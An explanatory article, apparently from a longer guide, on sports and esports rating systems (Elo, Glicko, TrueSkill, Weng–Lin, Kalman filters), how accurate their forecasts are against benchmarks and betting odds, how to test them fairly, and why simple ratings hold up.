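The first version of TrueSkill that Microsoft gave to testers treated each player's skill as fixed. Winn writes in *Allowing the skills to vary* that some players improved a great deal while their ratings stayed stuck at low values. When skill is treated as fixed, every match narrows the distribution of the estimate, and a very narrow distribution hardly moves. Winn reproduced the fault with 100 simulated players, one of whom improved in steps. That player's estimate lagged far behind, and the uncertainty band around it was too narrow to contain the true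 skill. Adding a little variance before each match removed most of the lag.

By default, TrueSkill adds random drift to a player's skill between matches, with a standard deviation of 0.083 points, one hundredth of a newcomer's sigma. In even one-against-one matches, sigma eventually settles near 0.8, and each win then raises the mean by 0.083, or 4 Elo points. An experienced player therefore has an effective K of 8, twice the drift in Elo points, which agrees with the rule for the best K when strength changes randomly. A newcomer's first match has an effective K of about 400.

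Glicko adds uncertainty to a player's rating as time passes, while TrueSkill adds it for each match. A Glicko player who returns after 12 idle periods has an RD of 130 instead of 50. A TrueSkill player with a sigma of 2 returns from a year away with a sigma of 2.002, so the forecast for the first match back is as confident as if there had been no break. Microsoft Research notes that this rule could be changed, and it probably should be when forecasting a sport with long injuries or off-seasons.

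Leaderboards use a different number, μ − 3σ, which a player's skill almost certainly exceeds. A player with a mean of 30 and a sigma of 5 scores 15 on the leaderboard, while one with a mean of 28 and a sigma of 2 scores 22. But the forecast depends on the means, and gives the first player a 0.60 chance of beating the second. Anyone forecasting from published TrueSkill ranks therefore needs each player's μ and σ.

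### Sharing a result between teammates

All members of a team have the same V and c, so their adjustments differ only in σ². If a newcomer with a sigma of 8.33 and a veteran with a sigma of 2 beat an identical pair, and all four players have means of 25, the newcomer gains 3.77 points and the veteran 0.22. The gains are proportional to the players' variances, 69.4 and 4, a ratio of about 17 to 1, so the newcomer gets nearly all of the increase even if the veteran contributed more to the win.

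This division is reasonable if the newcomer later plays with other people, because those results will correct the error. If two players never separate, the results measure only the strength of the pair.

Because TrueSkill sums the ratings of a team's players, adding a constant to every rating changes forecasts only when the teams differ in size. TrueSkill gives two newcomers, each rated 25, a 0.94 chance of beating a single newcomer. If the scale had started at zero, the same formula would give 0.50. The starting value of 25 is therefore an implicit assumption about how much an extra player is worth, and nobody estimated it from the game in question.

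Microsoft Research calls the additive model "an assumption". If someone plays better with friends than with strangers and splits matches evenly between the two, their rating will be too low for matches with friends and too high for matches with strangers.

Nikolenko and Sirotkin (2011), in *A New Bayesian Rating System for Team Competitions*, ran TrueSkill on 680 quiz tournaments with about 50,000 players, in teams that usually had six members but often fewer. Over the whole period, the additive model, which sums the members' performances, put 40.7% of pairs of teams in the wrong order, and averaging them instead put 44.2% in the wrong order. In the last 300 tournaments averaging did better, with 32.6% of pairs wrong against 39.5%, so its advantage appeared only once ratings had built up.

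The bigger problem in these data was ties, which sometimes involved dozens of teams. A new treatment of ties reduced the error to 22.9% while keeping the additive model. Adding a tuned team formula, based on the average with a small penalty for missing players, reduced it only to 21.2%. A forecaster who tests the additive model should therefore first check whether another part of the model is causing the errors.

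### The Halo 2 test

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on matches from the beta test of Halo 2, an Xbox shooting game. Their version of Elo used the normal curve and a K of 24. Since Elo has no rule for teams, they compared each player with every other player in the match, scored each comparison by the team result, and applied the average rating change. For each system, they counted the pairs of teams it had ranked in the wrong order before the match.

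In a second test, each system predicted the 20% of matches that the other had rated closest. A low error means that the system that selected the matches had rated lopsided ones as close.

| Game type | Elo, all matches | TrueSkill, all matches | Elo on TrueSkill's closest | TrueSkill on Elo's closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free for all (8 players) | 32.14% | 30.82% | 38.30% | 35.64% |
| Small teams (4 against 4) | 34.92% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 37.17% |
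| Head to head (1 against 1) | 33.24% | 32.44% | 40.57% | 30.83% |
| Large teams (8 against 8) | 39.49% | 38.15% | 44.12% | 29.94% |

Across all matches, the two systems performed similarly. TrueSkill was better in three game types, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, and slightly worse in small teams. The small-team gap is at most 85 of 27,539 matches and could easily be due to chance. TrueSkill's lead in large teams is about 16 of just 1,199 matches. The second test separated the systems much more clearly, and TrueSkill won it in all four game types.

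A third test checked whether draws were concentrated among the matches each system rated as closest, as they should be if it identifies close matches well. TrueSkill beat Elo on this measure in free-for-all and head-to-head games, but not in small-team games. Herbrich and colleagues suspected that the additive model caused the small-team result, because most of those matches were Capture the Flag, in which players take different roles. They did not explain the small difference in error rates.

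All these error rates measure only accuracy. Sigma mainly makes a forecast less confident when little is known about the players. Log loss would reward that, but Herbrich and colleagues did not report it.

### Weng and Lin's shortcut

For a match between several teams, TrueSkill has to repeat its calculation until it converges. Weng and Lin found a way to do without the repetition. An exact update requires the average slope of the log probability of the result over all the strengths the players might have. They take the slope at the current means instead, and compensate by adding the players' uncertainty to the noise. For two teams with the logistic curve, the forecast for team 1 and the new mean of one of its players are

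p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/c))

new μ_i = μ_i + (σ_i²/c) × (S − p)

This is an Elo update in which each player has a K of σ_i²/c, so teammates again share the adjustment in proportion to σ². The uncertainty shrinks according to

new σ_i² = σ_i² × (1 − γ(σ_i²/c²) × p(1 − p))

with γ as an optional brake. The noise here is 2β² for the match, however many people play, whereas TrueSkill adds β² for each player. With TrueSkill's starting values, each winner of a two-against-two match between newcomers gains 1.96 points instead of 2.97. Ratings from the two systems are therefore not interchangeable, even though both scales start at 25.

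On the Halo 2 data, Weng and Lin's logistic version had error rates of 30.59% in free-for-all, 33.97% in small teams, 32.53% in head-to-head and 37.30% in large teams. It beat TrueSkill in every game type except head-to-head, where it trailed by 0.09 percentage points. In small teams it also beat Elo, which had an error rate of 34.92%. It adds up the members' skills just as TrueSkill does, so the additive model can't be the whole reason TrueSkill trailed Elo in small teams.

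Weng and Lin's version with the normal curve, which TrueSkill also uses, did badly in free-for-all games, with a prediction error of 44.65%. They suspected that sigma had fallen towards zero too fast, leaving the means at extreme values. Limiting the fall in sigma more strongly reduced the error to 33.13%. Letting sigma fall too quickly hurts accuracy more than using a crude formula for the mean.

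The shortcut processed the free-for-all data in 1.2 seconds, against 13 for TrueSkill, with less than a fifth of the code. OpenSkill, an open-source library available in several programming languages, implements these rules. Licensing is part of its appeal, since Microsoft permits only Xbox Live games and non-commercial projects to use the TrueSkill name, according to the TrueSkill package's documentation.

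### Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill as Kalman filters

A Kalman filter tracks a moving object from noisy measurements. It repeatedly widens the uncertainty to allow for movement, then corrects the estimate, by more when the uncertainty is larger. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) derives Elo and close relatives of Glicko and TrueSkill by simplifying one such filter in stages.

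The full filter keeps a variance for each player and a covariance for each pair of players. The covariances record that errors in two ratings are linked. If A has played only B, for example, and B turns out to be stronger than expected, A must be stronger too. Glicko and TrueSkill drop the covariances and keep one variance per player. A further simplification gives all players the same variance, and another holds that variance constant. If the filter also ignores how the curvature of the log loss limits each step, the result is the Elo update, with

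K = σ²/s

Elo is thus a filter in which every player always has the same uncertainty. A K of 20 corresponds to a sigma of 59 points, and a K of 10 to 42 points. The lag-and-noise calculation also gave a typical error of 42 points for a player whose best K is 10.

Dropping the covariances makes TrueSkill's forecasts for a rematch less accurate. After one two-against-two match between newcomers, TrueSkill gives the winners a 0.75 probability of beating the same opponents again, while the exact answer under its own assumptions is 0.80. The first result gives much more information about the difference between the two teams than about any one player, but TrueSkill can store only the information about each player. This error mostly disappears when line-ups and opponents keep changing, but it matters more when teams keep meeting in the same formation. Szczecinski and Tihon simulated 20 individual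 players with random pairings and found almost no difference between the full filter and the version without covariances.

In the same simulations, Glicko performed almost the same as the filter with one variance per player, and TrueSkill was slightly worse. The filter's advantage over Elo appeared at the start and again after day 40, when five newcomers replaced five of the players. It faded as the simulated results became noisier.

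Real leagues gave it almost no advantage. Szczecinski and Tihon ran both methods on nine seasons of the National Hockey League and ten each of the English Premier League and the National Football League. These are log losses from the second half of the season, with three possible results in the football leagues and two in hockey:

| League | Always forecasting the average frequencies | Elo-type update | Filter with one variance per team |
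|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey (NHL) | 0.688 | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| Football (Premier League) | 1.061 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| American football (NFL) | 0.700 | 0.641 | 0.640 |

Early in the season, when tracking uncertainty should help most, the filter was no better than the Elo update in any league. Both methods used settings chosen to suit the same seasons. In the 2009–10 Premier League season, the filter's ratings reached their final values after about 50 days, compared with about 200 for the Elo update, but the forecasts barely improved.

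This is partly because league teams play equally often and start the season together, so their uncertainties stay nearly equal and a single K works for all of them. An individual sigma is much more useful in online games, where a newcomer may meet a player with a thousand matches.

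## How accurate are rating-based forecasts?

Ratings calculated from past results alone correctly predict the winner in about two thirds of professional video game matches and about 70% of men's tennis matches. Bookmakers do somewhat better. Accuracy depends much more on the sport than on the rating system.

*EsportsBench*, by Thorrez, is the broadest comparison and covers 20 professional video games. Fans and volunteer editors recorded the results on public websites, from 1998 for StarCraft, the oldest game, up to March 2024. Thorrez ran 11 rating systems on each game, choosing their settings on about 2 million matches and testing them on the most recent year, about 240,000 matches. For each system and game, Thorrez tried 1,000 random settings across a wide range and then 1,000 more near the best one, so every system received the same amount of tuning. The systems forecast all of a week's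 matches before using any of that week's results.

| System | Uncertainty | Mean log loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glicko-2 | per competitor, with volatility | 0.6004 | 66.0% |
| Glicko | per competitor | 0.6005 | 66.0% |
| TrueSkill | per competitor | 0.6028 | 65.9% |
| Kalman filter (normal) | per competitor | 0.6030 | 65.7% |
| Generalised Elo | one constant for all | 0.6045 | 65.5% |
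| Variance Elo | per competitor | 0.6049 | 65.5% |
| Weng–Lin (normal) | per competitor | 0.6062 | 65.4% |
| Kalman filter (logistic) | per competitor | 0.6064 | 65.2% |
| Weng–Lin (logistic) | per competitor | 0.6078 | 65.1% |
| Elo | none | 0.6083 | 65.1% |
| Multidimensional Elo | none | 0.6083 | 65.1% |

Glicko or Glicko-2 had the lowest log loss in 18 of the 20 games, but the differences are small. Averaged across games with equal weight, Elo's log loss is the same as if it had given every actual result a probability of 54.4%. For Glicko-2, the equivalent probability is 54.9%.

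In nine of the games, the competitors are teams of three to six players. Thorrez rated each team as a single competitor and had no data on who played, so a team that replaced three of its five players kept its rating. The test therefore did not use the team formulas of TrueSkill and of Weng and Lin. The results above come from an earlier edition of the dataset with about 2.2 million matches. The edition hosted on Hugging Face had 2.41 million by January 2025.

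### Why games differ more than systems

| Game | Elo log loss | Glicko-2 log loss | Glicko-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 0.4230 | 0.4135 | 80.1% |
| WarCraft III | 0.4735 | 0.4620 | 77.9% |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | 0.5353 | 0.5229 | 73.5% |
| Halo | 0.5882 | 0.5722 | 69.4% |
| League of Legends | 0.6371 | 0.6292 | 63.6% |
| Valorant | 0.6408 | 0.6369 | 62.6% |
| Counter-Strike | 0.6473 | 0.6375 | 64.2% |
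| FIFA (football video game) | 0.6624 | 0.6613 | 60.5% |

Glicko-2's log loss (lower is better) was 0.248 higher in FIFA than in StarCraft II. That difference is about 30 times Glicko-2's average improvement over Elo. Its largest improvement over Elo in any game was 0.016, in Halo.

Much of the difference in accuracy between games probably comes from who plays whom. Many esports tournaments are open to anyone, and in every game Thorrez found a small group of established competitors who play often and many entrants who appear only once or a few times. A match between an established player and a first-round entrant is easy to forecast, but a league of evenly matched teams has few such matches.

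Match length also affects log loss. *EsportsBench* counts a single game and a best-of-seven final as one match each. If the better side wins 60% of individual games, it wins 71% of best-of-seven series. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have a log loss of 0.673 on the single games and 0.602 on the series. The format alone accounts for this difference of 0.071, which is nine times the average gap between Elo and Glicko-2.

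Glicko-2 averages 0.623 on the nine team games and 0.582 on the 11 individual ones, where lower is better. StarCraft II, WarCraft III and Smash Melee account for the whole difference. The other eight individual games average 0.625, about the same as the team games.

### What separates the systems

Multidimensional Elo gives each competitor a rating and a short list of numbers that describe a playing style, so it can represent rock-paper-scissors patterns that Elo cannot. It scored the same as Elo in the benchmark. Thorrez suggests that such patterns are hard to find in data this noisy, but the method may also be at fault. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) finds that the usual formulas contain feedback loops that distort the estimated win probabilities, and proposes a corrected version. The benchmark is therefore better evidence against the usual version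 of multidimensional Elo than against the existence of such patterns.

Tracking each competitor's uncertainty helped more. All eight systems that do this had a lower mean log loss than Elo, by between 0.0005 and 0.0079. But tracking uncertainty does not guarantee better forecasts, because Weng and Lin's logistic version, which had the smallest gain, did worse than Elo in seven games, although it had beaten Elo in every game type of the Halo 2 test.

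Individual uncertainty doesn't explain all of Glicko's lead over Elo. Generalised Elo gives every competitor the same constant uncertainty, yet it improved on Elo by 0.0038, about half as much as Glicko did. Its gain comes from a step size that accounts for the curvature of the log loss. Glicko also processes each week's matches together, while the other systems process them one at a time, which Thorrez thinks may make their updates less stable. TrueSkill, which has individual uncertainties but no weekly batches, improved on Elo by 0.0055. Glicko-2, which adds a volatility for each competitor, improved on Glicko by only 0.0001.

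Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, also got similar results from Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill in almost all of their experiments on eight datasets. *Skill Issues* (2024) describes an earlier analysis of 100,000 matches of the shooting game PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, in which new players made all three systems perform worse, even though Glicko and TrueSkill track how uncertain each rating is.

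### Ratings against betting odds

Betting odds are the usual outside benchmark for rating systems, because bookmakers can use any information and lose money if their probabilities are poor. Comparing rating systems only with each other can't show how much they all miss.

Odds have to be converted into probabilities first. Decimal odds of 1.25 pay 1.25 for every 1 staked, so a bettor breaks even if the probability of winning is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If the opponent's odds are 3.80, the opponent's break-even probability is 0.263, and the two add up to 1.063. The extra 0.063 is the bookmaker's margin. The simplest correction divides both probabilities by 1.063, giving 0.753 and 0.247.

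Kovalchik (2016), in *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction*, compared 11 forecasting methods on 2,395 matches from the 2014 men's tour. One of the 11, a consensus of seven bookmakers, was the benchmark. To calculate it, Kovalchik removed the bookmakers' margin with a refined correction and averaged their log-odds.

The Elo version came from FiveThirtyEight, a data journalism site. Its K-factor is 250/(m + 5)^0.4 for a player with m career matches, which gives 131 in the first match, 39 after 100 matches and 21 after 500. At Grand Slam tournaments K is 10% higher. These are some of the results:

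| Method | Accuracy | Calibration ratio | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' consensus | 72% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Elo, whole careers | 70% | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| Elo, about one year of results | 67% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Formula using official rankings | 67% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Serve and return statistics, adjusted for opponents | 67% | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Bradley–Terry, two years of results | 65% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

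The calibration ratio is the number of wins forecast for higher-ranked players divided by the number they actually won. Career Elo's ratio is 1.03, and its difference from the ideal value of 1 could be due to chance.

Elo came closest to the bookmakers overall, but it was only modestly better than simple methods. The higher-ranked player won 68% of the matches, and a forecaster who gave every higher-ranked player a 68% chance would have had a log loss of 0.626. Career Elo improved on that by about 0.04, roughly half the bookmakers' improvement of about 0.08.

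The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula as Elo but did worse than the constant forecast because of the data it was fitted to. Kovalchik fitted it to games won within matches, separately for each surface, while Elo used match results. A player can win a match comfortably with little more than half of its games, so strengths based on games tend to make matches look closer than they are. As a result, the model forecast only 80% as many wins for higher-ranked players as they achieved.

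Elo trails the bookmakers partly because it has few results for some players. In matches with at least one top-30 player, Elo's favourite won 75% of the time and the bookmakers' favourite won 76%. In other matches, Elo's favourite won 59% of the time when the ratings used one year of results and 64% when they used whole careers, compared with 67% for the bookmakers' favourite. These results cover one season of men's tennis, so they may not apply to the women's tour or to other years.

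Forecasting methods rank in the same order in football. *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football* (Hvattum and Arntzen, 2010) uses an ordered logit model to convert the difference between two teams' Elo ratings into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. It compares two Elo-based models with six other methods. Both Elo models did significantly worse than the two methods based on bookmakers' odds, but better than the other four.

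Bookmakers can calculate ratings, and they also know about injuries, suspensions and expected line-ups. A rating reflects an injury only after the weakened team has played. If two teams are level and one loses a player worth 70 Elo points, its true chance of winning drops to 0.40 while the rating forecast stays at 0.50. This raises the forecast's expected log loss for that match by 0.020, more than any average gap between Elo and another system in the benchmark.

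It is hard to tell how much of the bookmakers' lead comes from team news. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested seven AI language models on every match of the 2026 men's football World Cup, with and without web access. It judged their forecasts by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual result and 0 for the other two). A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each result one third scores 0.667.

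Web access improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512 (lower is better). Injuries or line-ups came up far more often in the explanations from models with web access, but so did betting odds, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the odds. Forecasts made two hours before kick-off, when line-up news is usually available, scored only 0.002 better than those made a day ahead. This is weak evidence that late team news matters little on average, because the models may have used it badly.

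### International football and the 2026 World Cup

National teams are harder to rate because they play few matches. TeamRankings' *Historical Tournament Backtests*, a page from a company that sells predictions, covers 334 matches from seven past tournaments, each forecast from ratings available beforehand. The Brier score was 0.607 for a Bradley–Terry model, 0.612 for Glicko-2 and 0.635 for Elo, although the Elo figure covers seven extra matches. All three picked the right result 54% or 55% of the time. A version that combined Elo with roster information scored 0.641, slightly worse than Elo alone.

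Rezaei and Samadi (2026), in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, tested Elo-based models on the 128 matches of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. They used the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that treats a draw as closer to a win than a defeat is. The model that used only the Elo difference and the venue scored 0.219 and predicted 51% of the results correctly. Giving each outcome a one-third chance would score about 0.24 if a quarter of matches were drawn, so Elo's advantage was again small.

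Schröder and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds over all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, and 0.497 for the best language model with web access. Their study included no rating system. The analytics company uanalyse's *world cup 2026 predictions review* reports a Brier score of 0.533 for the company's own forecasts of the same matches, with 62 results right. The review does not present the company's model as purely rating-based, so neither source directly tests Elo against the odds. Scores from earlier tournaments are no substitute, because the 2026 field had 48 teams instead of 32 and may have produced more one-sided matches.

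Even a direct test on 104 matches would reveal little about which of two similar forecasters is better. Suppose the favourite's true chance is 0.65 in every match, and one forecaster says 0.65 while another says 0.60. The better forecaster's expected lead in log loss is 0.0053 per match, but the lead in a single match has a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,500 matches, or 14 World Cups of this size. Consistent with this, Schröder and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of their seven models.

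A single upset can also change how forecasters rank. *How Do You Grade a Forecast?* gives the example of Cape Verde's draw with Spain, to which a forecasting model called PELE had given an 11% chance and the betting market 7%. PELE's log loss for that match was 0.45 lower than the market's, which alone makes a difference of 0.004 in the tournament average. The title winner is even weaker evidence of a forecast's accuracy, since the top favourite usually has no more than a 20% chance, according to Andreas Groll, a statistician quoted in the University of Innsbruck's *Spain in the lead but title race remains wide open*.

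### How to test a rating fairly

Forecasts should use only the ratings from before each match, because ratings that already include the result make forecasts look much more accurate than they are. If two players with equal Elo ratings play a game that is a pure coin toss, with K = 20, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. A forecast calculated from the updated ratings gives the winner a probability of 0.529, for a log loss of 0.637 instead of 0.693. This false gain of 0.056 is seven times the average gap between Elo and Glicko-2. Fitting ratings to a whole season and then scoring them on the same season is the same mistake.

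Rezaei and Samadi's main result may be inflated by match results leaking into the model's inputs. They report that six months of rating history, compressed into one or two numbers, cut the ranked probability score from 0.212, for a model using the current Elo difference and recent goals, to 0.127 and raised accuracy from 52% to 68%. An improvement that large is suspicious, especially since two other models that extrapolated the same rating histories gained nothing. The first entry in each history is the rating for the month of the match. If that is the rating at the end of the month, it already includes the result. In their Elo system, a one-goal World Cup win between equal teams widens the rating gap by 60 points, so comparing that month's gap with the previous month's would partly reveal the winner. Rezaei and Samadi write that they used only data from before each match, so the leak is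 unconfirmed. Recalculating the histories with ratings from the day before each match would show whether there was one.

Thorrez's data give reliable dates but not reliable times, so a system that updated after every match could use the result of a final to forecast a semi-final played the same day. Forecasting all matches in a period before updating any ratings removes this risk. It loses some accuracy at long tournaments, where a forecaster following events live would know the results of earlier rounds.

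K and the other settings should be chosen using only matches played before the test. Using the test matches too favours systems with many settings most, because they can fit that season's chance results more closely. Thorrez fixed all settings before the final year. Kovalchik took the FiveThirtyEight formula from an article published in 2015, so the 2014 matches in the test may have influenced it. The formula has few constants, so any benefit was probably small.

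All the systems must forecast the same matches, and they should include a simple baseline, either the average frequency of each result or the official ranking. Log loss should be the main measure. Calibration should be measured on forecasts grouped by probability, since an overall ratio like the one in the tennis study can hide errors that cancel out.

Accuracy figures should also state how they treat draws. Elo can't forecast a draw as the most likely result, so Thorrez calculated accuracy from decisive matches only. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), which tests four rating systems on people's votes between chatbots, reports accuracy both with and without draws.

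When volunteers enter the data, a misspelt name splits one team into two, each with only part of the record. The Smash Melee records, also entered by volunteers, list the winner first 58% of the time, although the order means nothing in the game. Elo ignores the order, but a more flexible model could learn to favour the first name and would then seem to forecast better than it does.

A fair comparison should also include an estimate of how much of the difference could be luck. Thorrez gives no error bars, arguing that the order of the matches rules out the usual resampling. Their absence matters little for an average over 240,000 matches, but it does matter for Tetris, which has 1,401 test matches. One way to make this estimate is to treat the forecasts as fixed and compare two systems match by match. Schröder and colleagues calculated the difference in score for each match, randomly flipped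 the signs of these differences 10,000 times, and checked how often chance produced an average as large as the real one.

Finally, a single average can hide how accurate the forecasts are for the matches a forecaster cares about most. When Kovalchik split the results by ranking, Elo matched the bookmakers in one group and did worse in the other. Separate figures for newcomers, teams with changed line-ups and opponents from different regions are just as useful. *PandaSkill* (2025) examines League of Legends, where teams from different regions seldom play each other.

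## Why do the forecasts hold up when the assumptions are false?

Elo's formula assumes that every competitor has one fixed strength and that log-odds add up along a chain of opponents. Neither is strictly true of real players, yet Elo's forecasts are not much less accurate than those of methods that use more information. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin try to explain this using eight sets of results: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, the video game StarCraft, the online card game Hearthstone, the board game Renju, and LLM Arena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots.

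### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

Tang, Wang and Jin randomly split each set of games into two halves and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the first half. They then fitted the model to the second half twice, once in its normal form and once with the two players' first-half ratings as extra terms, each multiplied by a fitted weight. If the model is right, the second half's own ratings contain everything relevant, so the extra terms should improve the fit only by chance. In six datasets they improved it by far more than that, but not in Hearthstone and LLM Arena. For those two, the researchers substituted terms that can represent good and bad matchups, and the model failed that test as well. All eight rejections had p-values of 0.001 or less.

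The test with first-half ratings is weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. If the two weights are equal and opposite, the extra terms only change the rating gap, which the refitted ratings can already do, so the only new information is the sum of the two ratings. Tang, Wang and Jin chose at random which player to list first, so this sum should not help to predict the result even if the Bradley–Terry model is badly wrong. The six rejections may instead come from ratings being hard to fit for players with few games, since someone who won every game has no finite best-fitting rating. The same test failed to reject the model for Blotto, a strategy game known for rock-paper-scissors patterns.

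A more convincing version of the test adds the players' Elo ratings just before each game as extra terms. It rejected the model on all eight datasets when the ratings moved quickly, but with a step one eighth as large, it no longer rejected the model for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). However, current ratings predict better than constant ones whenever strengths change, so a rejection does not show whether the additive rule fails or players improve and decline.

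A tiny p-value also doesn't show that the model is badly wrong. The chess dataset has 11.6 million games, enough to detect departures from the model that are too small to matter to a forecaster. Log loss measures how much such departures affect the forecasts.

### Simple ratings against richer ones

Tang, Wang and Jin compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill with two methods that do not assume a single order of strength. Vector-valued Elo gives each competitor two lists of four numbers instead of one rating. The pairwise method ignores ratings and uses only the two competitors' earlier meetings, with the forecast

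(5 + wins) / (10 + games)

which starts at 0.50, as if the pair had already split ten games. These are the log losses for four of the datasets:

| | Chess | Tennis | StarCraft | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | 185,000 | 7,200 | 22,000 | 27 |
| Games per competitor | 125 | 53 | 39 | 4,626 |
| Elo | 0.6391 | 0.6242 | 0.5713 | 0.6898 |
| Glicko | 0.6349 | 0.6232 | 0.5689 | 0.6893 |
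| TrueSkill | 0.6308 | 0.6209 | 0.5828 | 0.6894 |
| Vector-valued Elo | 0.6387 | 0.6365 | 0.5832 | 0.6847 |
| Pairwise win rates | not reported | 0.6820 | 0.6753 | 0.6853 |

In tennis and StarCraft, vector-valued Elo did worse than all three simple systems, and the pairwise method was much worse still. In chess, vector-valued Elo slightly beat Elo but lost to Glicko and TrueSkill. The order reverses in Hearthstone, where the 27 "players" are types of deck and some decks do well against particular opponents. Even there the gains are small in absolute terms. A log loss of 0.6898 is equivalent to correctly giving every favourite a 54% chance, and 0.6847 to about 56.5%.

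Tang, Wang and Jin chose each system's settings using the same games on which they scored it. This should have helped the more complex systems most, so it is unlikely to explain the simple systems' success. Their version of Elo also used a step size that shrank over time instead of a fixed K.

### Regret, or the cost of learning

Suppose that someone could look back over all the matches and choose the fixed set of ratings that would have given the lowest total log loss. Elo's regret is its own total log loss minus the total from those ratings. This splits Elo's loss into two parts:

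Elo's loss = loss of the best fixed ratings + regret

The error of the best fixed ratings includes unavoidable luck and the misfit of the model, because even the best ratings cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern. Regret is the extra error from having to learn the ratings while forecasting. It can be negative when strengths change, because Elo's ratings can follow the changes, unlike fixed ratings.

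Each Elo update is a gradient step on the log loss of one match, as the earlier derivation showed. The log loss is also convex in the ratings, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms. Together these facts limit the regret without any assumption about how the results arise:

1. If Elo's forecast for a match has a higher log loss than the hindsight ratings' forecast, the slope of Elo's loss points away from the hindsight ratings.
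2. The update therefore moves Elo's ratings towards the hindsight ratings, apart from a small overshoot that depends on the step size.
3. Elo started a finite distance from the hindsight ratings, so it cannot keep losing to them by a large margin for long.

Write η for K/173.7, the step size in log-odds units, and R² for the sum over all competitors of the squared distance between their starting and hindsight ratings in the same units. After T matches, the argument gives

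average regret ≤ R²/(2ηT) + η

The first term shrinks as matches accumulate, while the second stays the same because K is fixed. At K = 20, η is 0.115, but the bound is loose. The chance variation calculated earlier for settled ratings implies an extra loss of about 0.014 per even match, which is still more than the average gap between Elo and Glicko-2 in *EsportsBench*.

Tang, Wang and Jin use a shrinking step to remove the lasting regret, and show that the average regret is then at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of competitors. Vector-valued Elo has no such general guarantee, because its log loss is not convex and a gradient step can move it towards a poor solution.

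The guarantee explains the pattern better than the size of the losses. With the constants in the proof, the limit on regret is about 21 × √(N/T), or 4.1 for the tennis data, whereas always forecasting 50% gives a loss of only 0.693. Each competitor would need nearly 1,900 games before the limit fell below 0.693. Experiments show that the actual regret is far smaller.

### Why the number of games decides

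A richer model usually has less misfit but more parameters to estimate. In the tennis data, Elo estimates about 7,200 ratings from 190,000 matches. Vector-valued Elo estimates about 58,000 numbers, and the pairwise method has a separate probability for each of 26 million possible pairings. At most 0.7% of those pairs ever met, so the pairwise method's forecast is usually at or near 50%.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, but their ratings always give A a 60% chance because the additive model doesn't fit this pairing. The error adds 0.022 to the expected log loss per match. The pairwise method will eventually learn the right figure, but it starts at 50%, which adds 0.082. On average, its forecasts are worse than those from the ratings until the two have met about 17 times, and its total log loss stays higher until about 55 meetings. In Hearthstone the average pair of decks met 178 times,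 while in tennis few pairs meet even 17 times.

To test this explanation, Tang, Wang and Jin simulated 100,000 games between players whose win probabilities had a clear order but did not follow the Bradley–Terry model. With 1,000 players, each playing about 200 games, Elo did well, while vector-valued Elo and the pairwise method made large errors because they had too few games to learn from. With 100 players and about 2,000 games each, these two more complex methods could do better than Elo. When the researchers also let strengths change and paired players of similar rank, vector-valued Elo became much worse with 1,000 players, but Elo still performed reasonably well.

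Real games show the same reversal. In the full Go dataset, with 60 games per competitor, TrueSkill had the lowest log loss, 0.6321, and vector-valued Elo had 0.6372. Tang, Wang and Jin then kept only players with at least 5,000 games and the matches between them. This left 480 players with about 2,150 games each, and vector-valued Elo beat Elo. It also won on a similar selection from chess variants, with about 8,200 games per player. These selections changed the kind of player as well as the amount of data, but the simulations did not have this problem and show the same pattern. The researchers put the reversal at roughly 1,000 games in the dataset per competitor, which means 2,000 played by each, since every game involves two.

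Even with plenty of data, a richer model can't improve much on Elo if there is little misfit to remove. LLM Arena had 129 chatbots with about 23,000 votes each, the most in the study, yet Elo's loss was 0.6607 and vector-valued Elo's was 0.6611. The best fixed ratings for each model, chosen in hindsight, also had nearly equal losses.

The choice of opponents probably also helps the simple systems. In the chess data, most games are between players within 20 percentage points of each other in the rankings, so forecasts seldom depend on adding up log-odds over a long chain of opponents. Elo is fitted to the matches players choose to play, and it mostly forecasts more matches of the same kind.

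### Cycles and multidimensional Elo

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, everyone wins half their games, so Elo gives them equal ratings and forecasts 50% for every match. Its average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.500 for a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. More games would not improve Elo's forecasts, because the whole gap comes from using a single rating per player, which cannot represent a cycle.

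*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact condition for Elo ratings to reproduce a set of win probabilities. For every three competitors A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the example they add up to 3 × ln 4, or 4.16.

Their multidimensional Elo adds a term for style. In its simplest form each player has a rating r and a point (x, y) on a plane, and with r in log-odds units,

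log-odds of A over B = r_A − r_B + x_A y_B − y_A x_B

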